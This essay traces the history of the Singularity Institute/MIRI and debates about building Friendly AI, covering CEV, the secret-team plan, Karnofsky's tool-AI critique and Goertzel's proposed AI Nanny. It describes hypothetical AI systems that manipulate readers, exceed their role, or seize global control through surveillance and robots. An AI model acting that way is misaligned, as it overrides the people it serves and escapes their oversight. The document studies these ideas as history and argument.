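Yudkowsky then looked back at an AI goal system he had designed in 1997, which was to pursue generally useful things while it searched for the true purpose of life. He concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing, a flaw he had missed for six years. It would have filled the reachable universe with generic tools, including "computers without programs to run".

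A commenter called Roko objected that many minds, including his own, are not utility maximisers, and that the simplicity of the formula is no reason to build one. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not utility maximisers. His argument only has to show that a very capable system *could* be indifferent to people, so it doesn't require every mind to fit the formula. Whether builders are likely to produce such a system is a separate question, which depends on how small a share of possible goals is human-compatible and how reliably anyone can give a system one of those goals.

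The change is hard to date because Yudkowsky was unsure of the year, and someone who was there remembered it happening about a year earlier than he did. Six years from 1997 gives 2003, the year MIRI later gave for the institute's shift to alignment. By December 2004 Yudkowsky was writing on the SL4 mailing list about how mistaken he had been about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. The institute had begun to warn the public by then. Emerson (2004), in the institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, announced a website, *3 Laws Unsafe*, timed for the release of the film *I, Robot*. The website's name refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people.

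### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

If an AI will pursue whatever goal it has, somebody must choose the goal. Yudkowsky's answer, published around May 2004, was *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, often shortened to CEV. He did not want the programmers to write down their own morality, since people in most earlier centuries would have written down something terrible. He proposed giving the AI a procedure instead:

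1. Model what each living person wants.
2. Work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together.
3. Find the wishes on which these improved versions of people agree.
4. Act on those wishes, and require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would obey his request without fulfilling his wish, which is to have the diamond. CEV applies the same idea to all of humanity, on questions where nobody can check the answer directly.

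The procedure was also supposed to prevent a war over the AI. If it consulted everyone equally, no group would gain by seizing the project to install its own values. Hibbard thought the new theory was better than the guidelines but still dismissive of politics before the Singularity. People who distrust a small team have reason to fight it even if the team promises to consult them equally, because they can't check whether the program does what the team claims.

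CEV's main weakness is that nobody can check its output. It follows the wishes people would have if they were wiser and better informed than anyone alive, and no such people exist to confirm or reject the result. If the AI calculates that humanity would on reflection want something repugnant, its makers must either trust it, which would be disastrous if the program has a bug, or override it and rely on their own judgement, which CEV was meant to avoid. The improved versions of people might also agree on little.

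Deciding whom to count is a further problem. Wei Dai, a cryptographer whose b-money proposal the Bitcoin white paper cites, gave a comic example in the 2010 post *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*. A villain who cannot beat the institute to AI uploads himself and makes a trillion copies. The world's seven billion other people then have about 0.7% of the weight. Excluding copies would stop him, but the programmers would then have to decide in advance who counts as a person, which is the sort of moral question CEV was meant to keep them from deciding.

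### Four mission statements

The institute's official purpose changed three times by 2013.

| In use | Purpose | Who builds the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 to 2006 | Create a Friendly, self-improving AI | The institute |
| From 2007 | Develop safe, stable and self-modifying AGI | The institute, apparently |
| From 2010 | Develop the theory and details of safe self-improving AI, and otherwise improve humanity's chance of surviving future technology | Unclear |
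| From 2013 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, by research, raising awareness, advice and, "as necessary", building it | The institute only if it must |

In *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, explains that the words "as necessary" were a compromise he and Yudkowsky reached while updating the bylaws early that year. Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or something equivalent to it, creating Friendly AI. Muehlhauser was less confident and hoped this would not be necessary. He noted that few people gave a nonprofit research organisation much chance of building AI first, but he also feared that the world's elites would ignore the problem until AI was only a few decades away, which might leave too little time to develop the mathematics.

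Muehlhauser's case for donating to MIRI began with the far future, which could hold almost everything of value. If superintelligence will largely determine that future, then present actions matter mostly through their effect on superintelligence. He compared the situation to sending a probe to distant solar systems, where nobody can reach the probe after launch and only what goes into it matters. The argument also requires that Friendly AI research be the best way to influence superintelligence. Muehlhauser thought this premise the most dubious and the least explored, and he listed strategy research and better forecasting as alternatives.

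In its strategy for the year, MIRI (2013) reduced its public outreach and shifted its priorities to the mathematics of Friendly AI. It had already given up the Singularity Summit, its annual conference. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser said that somebody had to start making technical progress and nobody else would. He also expected some strategic insights to come only from doing the technical work.

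### A small team behind closed doors

The institute's wording changed, but its plan stayed fairly stable. In a video posted online in 2011, Yudkowsky explained that someone had to build a Friendly AI, and that "'Someone' is us". Commenters quoted the video under Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025).

The planned Friendly AI team would have been tiny. The institute told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that it spent about $500,000 a year and that part of its work was laying the groundwork for this team. Yudkowsky's salary was $80,000, and visiting fellows received room, board and $1,500 a month. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Yudkowsky on what should happen if he died suddenly. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, would take responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and a colleague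 would watch for another Yudkowsky.

There were serious reasons to keep the team small. Dai's *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013) quotes Carl Shulman, a researcher close to the institute, arguing that a small team could adopt very high standards of proof and abandon any design it could not show to be safe. Yudkowsky called this "halt, melt, and catch fire". A company with investors, or a government project trying to win a war, would find that much harder.

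The reason for secrecy follows from Yudkowsky's remark that most of what one needs to know to build Friendly AI is a rigorous understanding of AGI in general. If he was right, publishing the work would mostly help people who wanted AGI and didn't care whether it was friendly. But secrecy made it hard to tell whether the work was good. A 2011 LessWrong post asked how the institute would deal with its reputation for lacking rigour, and claimed that essentially no academics believed it was doing high-quality research.

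### Wei Dai's objections

Dai had opposed the plan since 2004, probably first in an October message to SL4 that the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists as "SIAI's direction". He suggested that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and studying how to amplify human intelligence. He renewed the argument in 2025, claiming that the plan was bad given what people knew at the time, even if alignment had turned out to be technically easy.

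One of Dai's objections is that designers of a Friendly AI must answer philosophical questions about what morality is, how to make decisions and what makes someone the same person over time, and the AI may then fix those answers forever. He pointed out in 2013 that philosophers have solved virtually none of their significant problems to one another's satisfaction. He feared that Yudkowsky would get the answers wrong and believe they were right, rather than fail and waste donors' money.

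One commenter replied that this record is misleading, because once philosophers solve a problem, it moves into science and stops counting as philosophy. Dai answered that those were problems a proof or an experiment could settle, unlike the ones an AI designer faces. Yudkowsky expected the real answers to fit on a page once the confusion was gone. He thought philosophers who still argued about free will were too unlike him for their failures to be evidence about him. That is a poor reason for confidence, since someone who was wrong about free will could feel the same way.

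Another commenter in 2013 offered a better reply, that a machine might not need the answers if it could pursue what people would have wanted after thinking longer, or leave people in control to go on thinking. Dai doubted there would be time, because builders with simple goals, or none beyond next year's profits, would deploy each advance immediately while careful builders were still working out how to control it.

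Secrecy makes the philosophical problem worse. Dai argued in 2025 that a small team could never become confident enough that it had found every hidden flaw. The plan was therefore pointless if the team understood this and never switched the AI on, and reckless if it switched the AI on anyway. He compared the problem to cryptography, where researchers have published security proofs for the whole field to attack and still discovered years later that an assumption was false. He knew this problem first-hand, having described an attack on the widely used SSH2 protocol in 2002.

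A commenter defended the plan on the grounds that the team would build nothing unless it solved the problem. But this only postpones Dai's dilemma until the team *thinks* it has a solution. The commenter was willing to rely on comprehensive scrutiny. Dai would accept that if it meant scrutiny by thousands of leading researchers over years or decades, which a team in a secret race could not have arranged.

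The plan also raised a question of legitimacy, because it would have given a few people the power to alter or destroy the world. Dai argued that most of the world would have refused if asked. The same commenter thought these concerns were very serious, but that the team should perhaps go ahead anyway, depending on the situation. Dai found this surprising from someone who had signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which opposes building superintelligence without broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The commenter answered that nobody should build AGI, but that if somebody is going to, it might be right to build an aligned one first.

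Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who described his reply as about a quarter devil's advocacy, conceded nearly all of this but denied that it settled anything, because he thought every alternative to the plan was also very bad. He thought superintelligence needed ideas more than computing power, so someone would eventually build it. He argued that a large international project would invent its own moral philosophy too, overlook hidden flaws and leave a few insiders able to seize power.

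The disagreement comes down to three probabilities. Let *d* be the chance that the careful team's AI causes a catastrophe, *r* the chance that a rival's would, and *q* the chance that nobody builds one unsafely if the team holds back. Ignoring everything except catastrophe, the team should launch only if

*d* < (1 − *q*) × *r*

With *r* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.1, launching is the better choice if *d* is below 0.81, so even a very bad plan can qualify. Raising *q* to 0.5 lowers the limit to 0.45. Byrnes put *q* close to zero. Dai thought it was higher, and that the people estimating *d* were overconfident.

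Dai's remaining objection is that the plan lowered *q* by predictably encouraging others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and by drawing attention away from anyone calling for a pause. His evidence was that DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg first came across the idea of AGI in a talk by Yudkowsky, who later introduced DeepMind's founders to an investor. Byrnes replied that giving talks and making introductions are separate from trying to build the AI. He doubted that anybody founded DeepMind to beat MIRI, and thought DeepMind's founders probably did not consider MIRI a serious competitor. Byrnes's distinction weakens Dai's case against the building plan, but leaves open whether the publicity sped up the race. In 2004, Dai himself had recommended more publicity about the dangers.

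Dai proposed instead to delay AI and use embryo selection or cloning to raise a generation of geniuses who could solve the problem properly. Byrnes objected that today's geniuses mostly don't work on Friendly AI and have probably done more to advance unfriendly AI, so having more of them might just bring the same outcome sooner. This is a good objection to raising more geniuses, but it doesn't address the proposal to delay AI.

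Participants also disagreed about how far MIRI had ever held the plan. Dai first wrote that MIRI meant its AI "to take over the world", but changed this to "world-altering" after Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected. Habryka remembered MIRI as trying to solve alignment, build a research field and improve the judgement of future decision-makers. The early mission statements and Muehlhauser's account make it fairly clear that in 2013 Yudkowsky, at least, wanted MIRI or something like it to build a Friendly AI. A few years later MIRI's researchers had moved towards a more limited AI that would perform one protective task, such as destroying the world's stock of GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Dai thought destroying the GPUs would be useless because everyone would start making new ones the next day.

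Habryka thought events had confirmed Shulman's prediction that a small team could stop. MIRI pursued confidential research for several years, concluded that it was not working and gave it up. But the researchers abandoned designs that had visibly failed, which is much easier than abandoning one that the whole team believes is finished. Dai thinks it was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas fell so far short, because if they had almost worked, MIRI itself might well have destroyed the world.

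## Kurzweil, the Singularity Summits and the end of the name, 2005 to 2013

Ray Kurzweil, who had invented electronic keyboards and reading machines for blind people, brought the word "Singularity" to the general public with his 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*. In February 2011 *Time* magazine put his predicted date for the Singularity, 2045, on its cover, and less than two years later the Singularity Institute sold its name.

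### Kurzweil's date and Kurzweil's Singularitarians

Kurzweil's central claim, the law of accelerating returns, is that technological progress speeds up because people use the products of each stage to build the next. Any single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. By then engineers are looking hard for a replacement, which starts a new S-curve with a higher ceiling. Kurzweil counted five technologies in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Their S-curves, joined end to end, form a roughly exponential curve.

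Suppose that each technology lasts ten years and levels off at ten times the performance of the last. Three in a row give a thousandfold improvement in thirty years. But if the third arrives ten years late, or only doubles performance, the exponential trend breaks, and no one could have predicted this from the first two curves. The law therefore assumes that a good enough successor will keep arriving on time. Kurzweil's best evidence was that this had happened in computing for about a century.

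He also thought that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The figure comes out if the first decade runs at twice that rate, the second at four times and the tenth at 1,024 times:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460

The sum is fine, but nobody has a good unit for a "year of progress".

The date of 2045 comes from a more concrete calculation:

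1. A human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion brains do about 10²⁶.
2. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy a computer that does 10²⁶ calculations per second.
3. People will then spend about $10¹² a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000.
4. So each year's new computers will have about a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Even a large error in step 1 has a limited effect on the forecast. If a brain needs a thousand times more computation than Kurzweil thought, computers need ten more doublings to match it, which takes ten years if the computing power a dollar buys doubles every year. The gap between capacity and intelligence is a more serious problem, because a computer with enough capacity still needs the right program to be intelligent. Kurzweil expected researchers to find that program by reverse-engineering the brain,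 and he predicted that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029.

Kurzweil called anyone a Singularitarian who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. Unlike Yudkowsky's definition, his does not require wanting greater-than-human intelligence or working towards it. Someone who reads Kurzweil's book and starts exercising in the hope of living to see the Singularity in 2045 qualifies, and so perhaps does a reader who understands the argument and is horrified by it. The looser definition suits Kurzweil's forecast, which leaves little for activists to do.

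### The Summits and who paid

The Singularity Institute's first large donor was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. He offered to match donations up to $100,000 between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006, and joined the Institute's board of advisors before the campaign ended. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the first Singularity Summit was a one-day event at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. The Institute held one every year until 2012, either in the San Francisco Bay Area or in New York.

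The first programme put Kurzweil and Yudkowsky alongside sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmental writer Bill McKibben. Later speakers included the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the physicist Stephen Wolfram and Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer. The Institute hoped famous speakers would make its subject look serious, but it didn't require them to agree with it, and they mostly talked about other things. In *The Singularity Wars* (2013), Joshua Fox judged that the Summit had always been off-topic for the Institute. Even the Institute's own representatives, who occasionally spoke about the intelligence explosion, often strayed into rationality or scientific method. One supporter called it bizarre to give stage time to people who didn't really agree with the Institute.

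Some Summit talks were relevant to the Singularity Institute's work. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presented a study he had done with Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute. It covered 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a timeline. Many of those put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whether they were made in the 1950s or the 2000s, and there was little sign that experts predicted better than anyone else. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) concluded that nobody could say confidently that AI was near or that it was far off.

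The Institute told GiveWell in 2011 that the Summits brought in slightly more than they cost, so it depended on donors to fund almost everything else. From December 2010 to January 2011, Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, and Edwin Evans, a supporter who had come to the Institute through its writings on AI, matched donations up to $125,000. The Summits also brought people together. The philosopher David Chalmers went on to write a long academic analysis of the Singularity, and DeepMind's founders used the 2010 Summit to reach Thiel.

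### Two organisations with one name

In 2008 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, a private venture at NASA's Ames research park in Silicon Valley. It taught executives and entrepreneurs about robotics, biotechnology, energy and other fast-moving fields. It aimed to help people use accelerating technologies for humanity's benefit, while the Institute had come to think that one of them, artificial general intelligence, would be catastrophic by default.

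The names were easy to confuse, and the organisations overlapped. Kurzweil had been on the Institute's board until 2010, although a commenter on Fox's post who had read the minutes reported that, because of a miscommunication, he did not know he was a member for most of that time. The Institute's aims were also mixed, since Ben Goertzel, its director of research from 2007, was developing open-source AGI software.

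Fox thought that Singularity University had little to do with the Singularity, even in Kurzweil's sense, because it focused on the next generation of gadgets rather than on a future that would alter the human condition beyond recognition. Yudkowsky called this "technoyay". One commenter disagreed, arguing that the Singularity in Kurzweil's sense is the result of accelerating change and that the university was helping people contribute to it. Fox was willing to give up the word. Graduates were already saying "I was at Singularity last week", using it as the name of a school, like Harvard.

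### Karnofsky's critique

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had been hearing about the Institute since 2007. On GiveWell's blog in 2010, he called it a shame that many people laughed off discussion of AI's risks, but did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

On 10 May 2011 Karnofsky discussed the risk from AGI by phone with Tallinn. Dario Amodei, who would co-found Anthropic ten years later, joined the call. In the edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn put the probability of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits and compared safety research to defusing a bomb. Amodei doubted the comparison, because he thought the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI probably would not apply to what happened, and that the actions people associated with defusing the bomb might be the ones most likely to set it off. Karnofsky added that people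 who know nothing about bombs may have no useful advice for the bomb squad, but Tallinn thought doing nothing was much worse.

A year later Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong, explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute. According to the Alignment Forum's page *Holden Karnofsky*, the post became the site's most upvoted article up to that time, although most of its readers presumably sympathised with the organisation it criticised.

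**Karnofsky thought that even a design proven safe could be a disaster.** He imagined that the Institute had built a superintelligence, written what it considered an airtight argument that the goals were Friendly, and had 100 of the world's best-qualified people check the argument. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. Like Wei Dai, he feared a hidden mistake in the argument or in its definition of safety. The AI's model of the world might also have flaws that appeared only after the AI had changed its surroundings. In his experience, complex plans usually fail without feedback, and this plan allowed no trial run.

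The Institute replied that it had never thought Friendly AI was easy, but that not trying would be worse because somebody would then almost certainly build an unfriendly AI. That answer works only if the choice is between a Friendly agent and an unfriendly one, and Karnofsky had a third option in mind.

**AI could be a tool.** His example was Google Maps. It compares routes, scores them and displays the best one, which the driver can accept, change or ignore. It has no motive to trick the driver. Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as a difference in the second of two steps:

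1. Calculate which action, A, would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D.
2. A *tool* reports A, with its likely consequences and the alternatives. An *agent* carries out A.

If programmers can separate the steps, they can leave out the instruction to act. People could then use a very intelligent tool to study how to build a safe agent, which would make the earlier theory of Friendliness obsolete. Karnofsky thought this should be the default picture of AGI, since most software already worked that way. He also thought the Institute was increasing the danger by concentrating on agents.

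Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) argued that the second step is much harder than it sounds. Even Google Maps can't check every route, so its programmers have to choose a search method, and for harder problems the answer depends on that method as well as on the stated goal. Reporting the answer is difficult too. If the tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, a person who asks why may get an explanation that nobody can check.

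The obvious remedy is to require the tool to give answers that people understand, but then it has to choose its words by their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, the tool answers that death is inevitable, and the patient commits suicide. By the tool's measure the answer succeeded, because the disease is gone at no cost.

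Google Maps avoids this problem because it displays every route the same way, regardless of how the driver will react. The disagreement depends on whether a fixed display would be enough for the questions people most want a superintelligence to answer. It probably would not be enough to explain a new cancer treatment, and a program that tailors its explanations to persuade or inform is already steering part of the world, namely the reader. Tools may still be safer than agents, but the advantage is smaller than Karnofsky supposed.

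Yudkowsky also denied that tools are the natural form of software. A car adjusts its fuel mix without asking the driver, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds. He added that designing a safe tool would take nearly the same skills as designing a safe agent, so the Institute's work would not be wasted.

A tool might also not stay a tool. Tallinn had pointed out in 2011 that anyone could attach a simple "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for what to do and does it. In his example, the query is which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. A systems administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described an everyday version, in which people first write a program that answers a question and then, once it is reliable, let it act with as little human input as possible. Karnofsky had anticipated this objection.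 He argued that people reckless enough to unleash an agent would not slow down to use Friendliness theory either, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. This is a fair argument against relying on theory alone, but it also implies that inventing a safe tool would not be enough.

By 2016 Karnofsky himself was less confident in tools. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding successful behaviour, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. In 2012 he had also counted on people being able to see how a program reached its answer, but deep learning, which trains large neural networks, made that very hard.

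**The scenario was too specific.** The Institute's work would matter only if AGI arrived in roughly the form the Institute expected, before less general programs had changed the world or taught researchers much more about the problem. Karnofsky compared the work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or nonsensical.

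The Institute answered with an argument that didn't depend on a sudden intelligence explosion. It argued that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they won't necessarily do what people like, and that people can improve the odds and should start now. This is much harder to reject, but it is a weaker argument for donating to the Institute, because it supports almost any serious research on AI safety and gives little evidence about whether this team was doing the right kind.

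**The organisation looked weak.** Karnofsky complained that the Institute had few impressive endorsements. Supporters cited Thiel and Kurzweil, but after watching them at the Summits he suspected that both disagreed with the Institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think safety came from transparency and strong institutions. The Institute had avoided tests of its ability, such as developing a harmless commercial product. Many supporters believed without good evidence that they were unusually rational. The Institute spent most of its time on activities other than AI or Friendliness theory. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of that year's budget.

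Muehlhauser, who had become executive director six months earlier, accepted most of the criticisms of past management. When he first phoned the Institute's advisors, most told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Many of his reforms came from a beginners' guide to running nonprofits. Yudkowsky admitted that he lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it. The Institute responded to criticism of its activities by saying that it had first needed to find enough donors and potential researchers, and that commercial products would be a distraction.

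Some supporters told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of saving the world justified a donation. He rejected this argument because it would justify giving to weak organisations merely for having enormous goals. The Institute's leaders rejected it too, and argued that their chance of making a difference was not tiny. Karnofsky advised donors who cared about human extinction to put their money in a fund and wait for a better organisation.

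### Selling the Singularity

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit. 33rd Square's *Singularity University Keeps On Acquiring* (2012) reported that the university had also acquired the Singularity Institute's name and the singularity.org address. Muehlhauser explained that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000. The institute announced in its newsletter "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". It put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team. The announcements did not include the amount of the proceeds.

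The newsletter described the work the Institute was turning towards. In November four people, including Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Paul Christiano, had spent a week on one mathematical problem in Friendly AI. They estimated that their result was worth one to three papers. The Institute had also awarded Bill Hibbard, who had criticised it in the early 2000s, a $1,000 prize for work on safe AI design and made him a research associate.

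On 30 January 2013 the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) wanted to avoid confusion with the university. Some researchers it had consulted about possible names said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". A general name would also still fit if the work changed. Fox pointed out that the change removed two embarrassing terms, because "artificial intelligence" had been taboo in much of the software industry since the field's collapse around 1990.

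MIRI gained money, time and a name that a mathematician could comfortably list on a CV. *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) put MIRI's research and research advisors at the front of its new website. But MIRI lost its largest public platform, which Tallinn had valued as a place to spread ideas about AI risk, and its media director left that January. It also gave up its influence over how the public understood the Singularity. People who looked up the word would now mostly find Kurzweil's optimism, with fewer reminders that the Singularity's original promoters had come to fear it.

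### Rationalists and effective altruists

The Institute's supporters already had another place to gather in LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded in February 2009. He had been writing about rationality on Robin Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias* since 2006. He had found that writing about future technology didn't attract enough people who could think sensibly about it, so he set out to teach clear thinking first. In 2010 he began publishing a fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and at least four of MIRI's major donors in 2013 first came across the organisation through it. The Institute moved its rationality training to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, in 2012.

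People on LessWrong increasingly called themselves rationalists. Many also joined effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways of doing the most good. When Karnofsky met some of its future members in 2007, altruism did not seem to him their main interest. In 2010 LessWrong held a contest for the best article on efficient charity, and by 2013 the term "effective altruism" was in common use. The movement's EA Global conferences eventually took over some of the Summit's subjects.

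The new names, "rationalist" and "effective altruist", implied fewer commitments than "Singularitarian" had in Yudkowsky's sense. The first describes how someone tries to think, and the second describes what they are trying to achieve. Someone could use either name and believe that people should build AGI quickly, slowly or never. The change made it easier to recruit economists, philosophers and donors who would have found the old name ridiculous, and easier for members to argue for stopping AGI development without leaving the group.

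Karnofsky's change of mind brought the two communities closer. In 2012 he had assumed that AI experts ignored the Institute because they had strong arguments against it. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he found that many had not thought about the risk, or feared looking unserious if they discussed it. The favourable reception of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* also surprised him, and by early 2015 he accepted that the danger was real. Being wrong about the experts did not by itself answer his objection that an untested Friendly AI would probably fail, but he also thought MIRI had become better run. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and another $3.75 million in 2017.

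## The case for open AGI development, 2001 to 2026

Ben Goertzel, the Singularity Institute's director of research from 2007, expected much the same future as his colleagues but disagreed with them about who should build AGI. He has argued since the early 2000s that AGI is more likely to benefit people if many developers work on it in public than if a small team develops it in secret.

As a child, in about 1973, Ben Goertzel found the physicist Gerald Feinberg's *The Prometheus Project* (1968) in a used bookshop. Feinberg predicted that machines smarter than people would arrive within decades, and asked who should decide what to do with them. In Liron Shapira's 2026 debate *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel recalled that Feinberg wanted the United Nations to install computers around the world so that people could vote on it.

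By 2000 Goertzel was running Webmind, a New York company trying to build AGI. Yudkowsky visited and urged the staff to slow down and work on ethics. Goertzel writes in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* that Yudkowsky also showed him the Flare programming language on that visit. The Institute started work on Flare only in 2001, so Goertzel either saw an early design or has the year wrong. Webmind collapsed in 2001. Goertzel started another company, Novamente, and continued the argument on Yudkowsky's SL4 mailing list.

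### How AGI became a research field

Most AI researchers of the time worked on narrow problems, and many avoided talk of thinking machines. Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book for the minority who still wanted to build them. Shane Legg, a former Webmind employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the title "artificial general intelligence". The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 260* credits Goertzel with coining the phrase, but the physicist Mark Gubrud had already used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, though the publisher's date is 2007. Yudkowsky wrote one chapter.

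Once the field had a name, Goertzel could organise meetings about it. He organised a workshop in 2006 and the first full AGI conference in 2008, and the conference became annual. The book's definition, which Globaia quotes, requires a program that solves complex problems in many domains and controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". OpenAI's later definition requires only that a system outperform people at most economically valuable work, which a machine could presumably do without having worries or feelings. Goertzel had something closer to a person in mind, which may be why he came to describe alignment as a kind of parenting.

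In 2008 the Institute and Novamente provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project based on Novamente's code. OpenCog's separate programs for logical inference, pattern-finding and learning all work on one shared network of knowledge, so one can help when another gets stuck. For a short time, the Institute was funding AGI software that anyone could download while also planning a confidential Friendly AI team.

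OpenCog was the only research Goertzel directed at the Institute. After Michael Vassar succeeded Tyler Emerson as leader, the Institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. Goertzel gave up his title and stayed on as an adviser.

### The "Scary Idea"

In 2010 Goertzel described his AGI work on his blog, and commenters told him they hoped it would fail so that it didn't kill everybody. One compared going ahead without being 100% sure of safety to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel replied that October with an essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which the think tank IEET also published. It defines the Scary Idea as the claim that building advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" will very probably end the human race.

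Goertzel accepted that AGI *could* kill everyone. He objected to "very probably", and complained that nobody had set out a clear argument for it. He therefore reconstructed one himself:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably drift into having little respect for them.
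3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, meaning an intelligence explosion that people have little hope of stopping.
4. A hard takeoff that begins with anything other than a provably Friendly design will very probably produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist.

He found the premise about random minds plausible, though he thought broad intelligence might bring empathy. His better objection, made in 2025, was that nobody will pick a mind at random, because builders start from human ideas and give the system some human purpose. He is right, so we can conclude little from the first premise unless near misses are also fatal, which is the second premise.

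Goertzel doubted that values are fragile, because human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms. Yudkowsky had argued in 2009 that leaving out a single value could ruin everything. His example was a mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom, which might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. The historical changes Goertzel cited took place in human brains, which work in mostly the same way from one century to the next, so they are poor evidence about a machine that lacks one of those values. But Yudkowsky's example applies only to a machine that pursues its goals to the limit, and not every AGI has to do that.

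Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely until an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human. He expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual. His whole plan depended on this, because gradual progress would give researchers time to study weaker systems before anything irreversible happened.

He had no strong view on the last premise, that a takeoff without a proof of Friendliness ends badly. He thought the odds would depend on features of the AGI that researchers would discover by experimenting. But not knowing the odds of killing everyone is also a reason to find out before going much further. The Institute doubted that experiments on weak systems would reveal what a much stronger one would do.

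Goertzel also thought a proof of safety was probably impossible. A proof about a computer program relies on assumptions about the physical world, and physicists revise those. Nobody can define "friendly to humans" precisely enough to prove anything about it. His own GOLEM was the closest thing to a provably safe design he knew of, but it would need an impractical amount of computing power.

The Institute's side eventually conceded part of this. Muehlhauser wrote in 2013 that mathematical proofs improve safety without guaranteeing it. He began his January 2012 debate with Goertzel, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, by listing points on which they agreed, including that humanity was on a risky course in general. Goertzel thought it almost obvious that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value. So either he was very confident that his own design would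 lead to a controlled explosion, or he accepted a substantial risk of disaster and thought it worth taking.

The 2010 essay suggests that Goertzel thought the risk worth taking. He joked that refusing to build AGI out of speculative fear would kill his grandma, since AGI could cure diseases and extend lives. About 0.7% of the world's people die each year. Even if AGI ended all death on the day it arrived, delaying it by a year would, in expectation, save more of the people now living than it let die, provided the delay lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. The joke doesn't settle whether delay would lower the risk. Goertzel could reply that it might not, or that it might raise the risk by leaving other dangerous technologies unsupervised.

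His alternative was to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, helpers for scientists, video game characters and robot maids, and study their ethics as well as their thinking. Once researchers had a good theory, humanity would decide together whether to create a superhuman AI, pause, or build what he called an "AGI Nanny".

### The AI Nanny

Goertzel developed the last of these options in a 2012 article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, "Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?" The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to surveillance systems worldwide and control of a large force of robots. Its designers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence. It would work to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would stop anyone from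 developing technology that threatened its mission. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

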